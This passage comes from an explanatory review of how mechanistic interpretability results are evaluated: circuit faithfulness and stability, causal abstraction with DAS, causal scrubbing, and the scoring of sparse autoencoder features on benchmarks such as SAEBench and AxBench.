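The Docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the circuit as minimal in their main results but not in their appendix, where fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random edges.

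A pass in the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal, and they did not study how often the tests miss such departures. The minimality test is also stricter than Wang and colleagues' definition. It removes one edge at a time from the full circuit, so two edges that can stand in for each other may both look unnecessary. Some of the failures may reflect this redundancy in the model. Even so, the researchers could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges at once, and a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

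The trained models' circuits did better in more lenient tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. This test is lenient because a random 90% of the edges will probably leave out something the task needs, but the result does show that the circuits are far from arbitrary.

Shi and colleagues also measured the damage from removing each circuit. With resample ablation, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that measuring this damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

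### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Researchers usually report one circuit from one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit would change with a different set. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which are fast ways to search for circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in their analysis, and patching each one separately on many prompts would be slow. EAP instead estimates an edge's effect by multiplying two quantities:

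- the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations;
- the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation.

A gradient at one point can mislead if the response isn't linear, so a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and counterfactual inputs. Researchers then combine each edge's scores across prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

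An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when it is calculated exactly. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects the final circuit, they drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They did this for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index varied widely across tasks and models. Every sample gave the same circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, while the index was 0.33 for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama.

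Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight model and task combinations they report figures for, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches it.

Newly generated prompts and paraphrases gave more stable circuits, with average indices of 0.79 and 0.80. These results are hard to compare with those from resampled prompts, because circuits for IOI in the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the resampling runs but on 15% in the runs with new prompts. The paraphrasing runs also left out subject–verb agreement.

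Changing the search settings can also produce a very different circuit with almost the same faithfulness. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. One of these circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, but they shared only three.

The overlap figures may exaggerate the problem, because the Jaccard index gives marginal and essential edges equal weight. When the researchers varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits. The circuits may share a core set of edges and differ in the marginal ones.

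### Whether the score picks the better circuit

Automated methods use faithfulness to guide their search, and researchers use it to choose among the results. Both uses work only if the better circuit gets the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model.

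Their main faithfulness score, F, is the negative of the KL divergence, averaged over 100 prompts, so higher is better. To decide which circuit really was better, they used 100 other prompts and a second measure, Q. This is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model when resampling supplies everything outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that are correct. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, the score misranks the pair when:

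Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. They made variants of each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. They used no search method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. When F used resampling, it misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of variants, depending on the task.

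They then changed the ablation used for F and kept Q the same. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, so F was no better than chance at picking the circuit with the higher Q. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher gave correct answers 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other. On IOI, the rate rose from 6.1% with resampling to 19.5% with zero ablation and 24.7% with mean ablation.

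The second experiment used circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other automated methods. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that matter little, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. With resampling, F misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Scores based on logit differences or probabilities gave similar overall rates.

Most of these errors were small, with a median difference in Q of 0.67 percentage points between the misranked circuits. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, because each of the 100 test prompts was run with three different sets of replacement values. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings, or 0.7% of all the pairs compared, involved a difference of five points or more. Many of the rest could be chance differences between circuits that are about equally good. That explanation doesn't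 fit zero ablation in the first experiment, where the median difference was 14 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit still take input from components outside it, and ablation replaces that input. One circuit may score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it doesn't explain the intact model any better.

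To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the second experiment that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points. They restored the intact model's signals at some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections of connections per pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection made F rank the circuit with the higher original Q above the other, on both the prompts used for the search and the other set. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

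This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the researchers had many attempts at each pair and ran no matched random controls. If similar restorations would reverse *correct* rankings just as often, the 96 repairs would mainly show that close rankings are easy to reverse. Restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

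### Is the test of misranking fair?

Q also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it is not a neutral standard. When F uses resampling as well, the two measures differ only in their prompts and in what they compare. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but a different top answer. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% has the same top answer but a divergence of 1.57. F ranks the first circuit higher, while Q ranks the second higher. Some misrankings could therefore occur because F and Q use different but reasonable definitions of faithful behaviour.

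When F uses zero ablation, the comparison is biased towards resampling. The 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the two ablations rank the same circuits very differently, which fits Miller and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. If Geng and colleagues had used zero ablation for Q, resampling might have looked like the faulty method. On Greater-Than, Q also gives credit for correct answers even where the full model makes a mistake, so it measures performance rather than similarity to the model.

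Q has some independent support. In InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain known mechanisms, the correct circuits agreed with the full models on at least 97% of answers. The published IOI circuit reached 99%, and Q generally fell as the researchers swapped out more of a circuit. But the published Docstring circuit reached only 34%, and many of the automatically discovered circuits did better. The experiment can't show whether the Docstring circuit is a poor account of the model or Q is a poor test of it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. Their results are stronger evidence that a score from one ablation can fail to predict behaviour under another than that such a score picks the wrong mechanism.

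## How can one test what a part of the model represents?

A faithfulness score measures how well a set of components reproduces a behaviour, but not what information any of them carries.

### What a probe leaves open

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this is easy to see. For an input *x*, it computes three hidden activations and an output:

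h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe could read *x* perfectly from either h₁ or h₃. But h₁ has a weight of zero, so changing it never affects the output.

A probe can also compute something that the network doesn't. For example, if an activation in a network that adds two-digit numbers contains both ones digits, a flexible probe could add them and work out whether there is a carry, even if the network never computes one.

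### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. For addition, the model might be:

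- **carry** = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise
- **ones** = the last digit of that sum
- **tens** = the two tens digits plus the carry
- **answer** = 10 × tens + ones

The researcher then proposes an alignment, which matches each variable with a part of the network. For example, the researcher might match the carry with the output of one MLP layer. An interchange intervention tests this match by making the same swap in the causal model and in the network. The swap in the network is ordinary activation patching.

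1. Take a base input, 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take a counterfactual input, 30 + 47. Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0.
3. In the causal model, compute 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the answer is 32.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, but give the matched part the activation it has on 30 + 47. If that part represents the carry, the network should also answer 32.

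Because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| Output after the swap | What the swapped part appears to carry |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing the answer depends on, or something another part can supply |
| 32 | The carry |
| 47 | The ones digit |
| 37 | The carry and the ones digit |
| 77 | The whole answer, or everything needed to compute it |

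Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1 / |P|) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

P is the set of pairs, *b* is the base input and *s* is the counterfactual input. N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap, and A(b, s) is the causal model's. The bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so IIA is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

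An IIA of 100% means that the causal model correctly predicts the result of every swap tested. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that other causal models may fit the same network. Researchers treat lower scores as degrees of approximation and have no fixed pass mark.

The score also depends on which pairs are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. In the addition example, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time. In those cases the swap should leave the answer unchanged. If the network adds perfectly, a part that has no effect would therefore get an IIA of 50.5%. Testing only pairs of sums with different carries would reduce its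 score to zero.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Swapping whole neurons works only if each variable is represented by its own separate neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this method fails. A small network computes "*p* and *q*" from inputs of 0 or 1. It rotates the pair (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees to get the activations of two neurons, then adds the activations and subtracts 1.8. If the result is positive, the network's answer is "true".

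When *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94. When both inputs are 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. To change *p* from 0 to 1, a researcher might copy the first neuron's value from the second case into the first. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", but the causal model gives "true". If the researcher first undoes the rotation, one coordinate is exactly *p*, and swapping it gives the right answer.

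Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a place in the network and the number of coordinates, *k*, that the variable will occupy.
2. Rotate the activations from the base and counterfactual inputs with a matrix R.
3. Replace *k* of the base's coordinates with the counterfactual's. The remaining coordinates hold everything else.
4. Rotate back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the causal model's.
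5. Adjust R slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The rotation is a featurizer, and the success measure is again IIA. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). Their causal model had a variable for each pair. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and about 50% for chance. However, these scores were measured on the same examples used to learn the rotation.

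They also studied BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But when they applied DAS again inside that subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. Even a perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at the place where the swap occurs.

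### Making every swap that should be harmless

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, instead makes swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether performance stays the same.

If a component represents only the carry, replacing its activation on 17 + 25 with its activation on 38 + 14 should not change the model's answer, because 8 + 4 also produces a carry. If researchers hypothesize that a component is irrelevant, they can use its activation on any sum. The algorithm works backwards from the output and repeats these replacements at every step, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

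Researchers then measure how much of the model's performance survives:

performance recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline is the loss when the labels are shuffled at random. A perfect hypothesis should recover 100%, but Redwood Research accepted lower scores and acknowledged the inconsistency. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and a more detailed version that combined them recovered 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which means the lower score doesn't make it a worse explanation than the vaguer ones.

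The method was more informative about induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. A simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. A revised account that allowed information to flow along several more routes recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. Like a faithfulness score, it can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components that lower the model's performance. One of the researchers later wrote that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores.

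### When a swap works through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. In their three-neuron network, h₁ carries the input but has no effect on the output. Meanwhile h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. They patched along the direction halfway between the two, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using the standard rule:

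patched h = base h + (v·counterfactual h − v·base h) v

With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the patch changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input itself had been changed to 5. The variation in h₁ has made h₂ nonzero, although the unpatched network sends the signal only through h₃.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, and patched it to make the model predict the wrong name. They searched once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task according to Wang and colleagues, and once in the residual stream just after that layer.

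An MLP's final matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions and patched again. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the Name Mover Heads don't read. The fall in logit difference is given below as a percentage of the original value, so a fall of more than 100% means that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

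| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect these directions to exist in any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

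Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that the proposed test would also reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, patching h₃ gives the correct output, 5. When they removed the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gave only 1.8, so the test would class h₃ as illusory too.

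That figure depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length one before patching. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the same test on the dormant-pathway direction. Without rescaling, the dormant-pathway direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. In both cases, the test can't identify the dormant pathway in this network, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output.

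They read the GPT-2 result, an IIA of 4.2%, as a failure to find any structure, because the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. A large percentage fall in logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

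Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Many patches did change the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction matches only the uninteresting algorithm "return the counterfactual input's answer", and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

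Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got almost the same IIA, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. But the two teams disagree about whether an explanation should include a pathway that is inactive in normal use. For a researcher who wants to know how the model normally computes its answer, the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is a good reason to leave the MLP direction out of the explanation.

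### When the map is too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
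- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

The map can act roughly like a lookup table. Different inputs produce different activations, so the map can assign each activation whatever values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the map can turn that combination into an activation that produces the required output.

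In their experiments, they used a reversible neural network as the flexible map and reached an IIA of over 80% on the four-object task in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the IOI task. The single variable in their causal model recorded whether the sentence had the form "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task and these models can't.

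In practice, the flexible map did not fit every causal model. A model whose only variable was the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues found that the activations seemed to contain the object's identity, and suggest that their map was too small to use it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. If implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational states, then too many systems implement too many computations. Geiger et al. accept that the theory needs limits on which mappings to allow, and argue that researchers should study what those limits are in terms of generalisation and prediction.

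### Restrictions and tests that make the score informative

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. But a linear map will miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, and researchers who assume that storage is linear can't also test whether it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that also can't lengthen any vector, which prevents them from amplifying a faint signal.

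Even a linear map can create some structure that the network did not learn. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, IIA stayed at chance if the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the same kind of map scores 100% on both the trained and untrained networks, the score is not evidence of what the network has learned. Researchers can also report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. In the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer flexible maps reached a perfect score only later in training, which is evidence that training made the variable easier to read and change. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit on the map's complexity.

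Testing a map on new data can expose a lookup table, but only if the data differ from the training data in the features the table could have memorized. The maps that scored high on random networks were tested on new inputs, but the IOI inputs used the same names as in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the IIA on IOI was low. A comparable test for the addition network would train the map without any sums whose ones digits are 7 and 5, then check whether it still finds the carry in 17 + 25.

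Generalisation doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. They found the dormant pathway by patching the whole MLP and by removing the disconnected part of the direction. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which every layer's output has to pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

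## How are the features found by sparse autoencoders scored?

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so nobody knows in advance what its latents should represent, whereas DAS starts from a variable that a researcher has already named. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They said they had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. Other measures test whether people can understand the latents, whether the latents match known concepts, and what happens when researchers change them.

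### Reconstruction and sparsity

Explained variance measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average activation every time. Researchers report it alongside L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. In the largest SAE, however, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

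Explained variance gives every error the same weight, even if later layers ignore some directions and depend on others. Loss recovered instead measures how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

loss recovered = (zero loss − SAE loss) / (zero loss − model loss)

The zero loss is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose the loss is 12 with zeros, 2.7 with the SAE's reconstruction and 2.5 with the original activation. The score is then (12 − 2.7) / (12 − 2.5) = 9.3 / 9.5 = 0.98, which is close to the perfect score of 1 because zeros raise the loss so much. The rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.7 still means that the model gives the correct token about 18% less probability on (geometric) average.

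An SAE can reconstruct activations well with few active latents without those latents being meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having a separate latent for each activation.

### Automated interpretability

Automated interpretability scores use a language model to describe each latent and then test the description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. A separate copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 test passages would activate the latent. Half of the test passages activated it and half were random, so guessing would score 50%.

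This test is easy when the comparison passages are random. If a latent responds only to tennis, the description "sport" would still separate most of its passages from random ones. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the activating text matched a description. A high rating shows that the concept is present when the latent is active, but the latent may be inactive on other text that contains the concept. Neither score tests whether the model uses the latent.

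### Finding and removing known concepts

Sparse probing starts from a concept with labelled examples, such as positive sentiment. Researchers choose the *k* latents whose average activations differ most between examples with and without the concept, then train a linear probe on those latents alone. High accuracy with *k* = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well. But Korznikov and colleagues warn that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

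Other measures change the latents and check whether only the intended concept is affected:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** begins with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a separate classifier for each class. If removing the latents for one profession lowers its classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the others' by 5, the difference is 25 points.
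- **Unlearning** pushes latents linked to biology to negative values whenever they are active. The model should then do worse on hazardous biology questions but not on other subjects.
- **RAVEL** copies selected latent values from one entity to another. After a swap from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning all need concepts that someone has already labelled, so they leave most of the dictionary untested. SCR and TPP also measure the effect on classifiers that take the SAE's output as input, without running the language model. RAVEL and unlearning test the language model, but changing a few latents may be enough to alter its behaviour even if many others carry the same concept.

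### Feature absorption

Sparsity can make a latent miss some of the cases it seems to cover. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But if the "snake" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the "starts with S" latent off for that word. This lowers L0, the number of active latents, without making the reconstruction worse.

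Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because more specific latents represent the concept there instead. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that activates on 95% of words beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If it never activates on other words, its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it detects, is still 0.97. Someone who reads only the passages that activate it would see no errors. Ablating the latent would also leave the first-letter information in the words it misses.

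Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They used sparse probes to find the main latents for each letter. Some letters needed more than one. For "L", F1 rose sharply when the probe could use two latents, a sign that the feature had split, while for "N" it barely changed. Absorption occurs on words where these main latents fail and another latent supplies the missing information. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption, so making an SAE sparser can make its latents less reliable.

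### Where SAEBench's measures disagree

SAEBench combines eight evaluations: loss recovered at a given sparsity, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP, unlearning and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

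Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, as does a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts in the early latents instead of splitting them up. On Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than two simpler designs, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, and BatchTopK, which fixes only the average over a batch. But Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

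Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and interpretability but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR also worsened with size in most other designs. The best sparsity depended on the task. TPP and RAVEL scores were best with L0 above 400, whereas sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They do not combine the eight measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

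### Tests on synthetic features

On synthetic data, researchers can compare latents with the features they built into the data. Korznikov and colleagues made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For instance, only three features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

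Real features probably vary in frequency. When the synthetic features also varied in frequency, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only when a more general "parent" feature is present. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because real models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents. One of the main scores is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

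MCC = average of |cos(latent direction, matched feature direction)|

The average is over the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Matryoshka SAEs again recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, but their highest average F1 was only about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so most of the missing information was available in the activations.

The SAEs with the best reconstruction used Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, but they recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The researchers treat the benchmark as a minimum test. Its features are all single directions, so passing it wouldn't show that an SAE can handle a feature like the circle that represents the days of the week.

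Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same synthetic model to check measures from SAEBench, which he co-authored. He included a perfect SAE built from the true features. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents removed. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed both fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

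He also ran each measure five times on the same SAE to see how much its score varied. For sparse probing with one latent, the scores of two SAEs, each run once, would have to differ by at least 0.035 to show a real difference between them. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the required difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. A newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure, but it also separated similar SAEs poorly.

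Matryoshka SAEs came first on five SAEBench measures, but two of these were SCR and TPP, and those results are now weak evidence for the design. The other three measures and SynthSAEBench still support it.

### AxBench: comparison with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other ways of detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. It takes 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and uses a language model to write examples of each. The tests cover two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

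The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The passages without the concept included difficult cases that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

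| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of finetuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either method.

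The two SAE rows suggest that poor descriptions caused much of the detection problem. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917 without changing the SAE. Wu and colleagues say the automatic descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But the bag-of-words classifier, which counts words without looking inside the model, scores almost as high as 0.917. The test passages apparently contain enough telltale words that a high score is weak evidence that a latent represents the concept. Better detection also didn't improve steering.

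Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Random latents with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as before.

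This shows that some latents steer well once researchers find and properly label them, but not that a typical latent does, because the method keeps only the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so those labels may be easier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results for SAEs on a practical safety task in 2025.

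### Would random weights score as well?

Untrained networks are as useful a control for SAEs as they are for DAS. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can find interpretable latents in transformers with randomly initialised weights. Such latents must reflect patterns in the input and how the architecture passes them on.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

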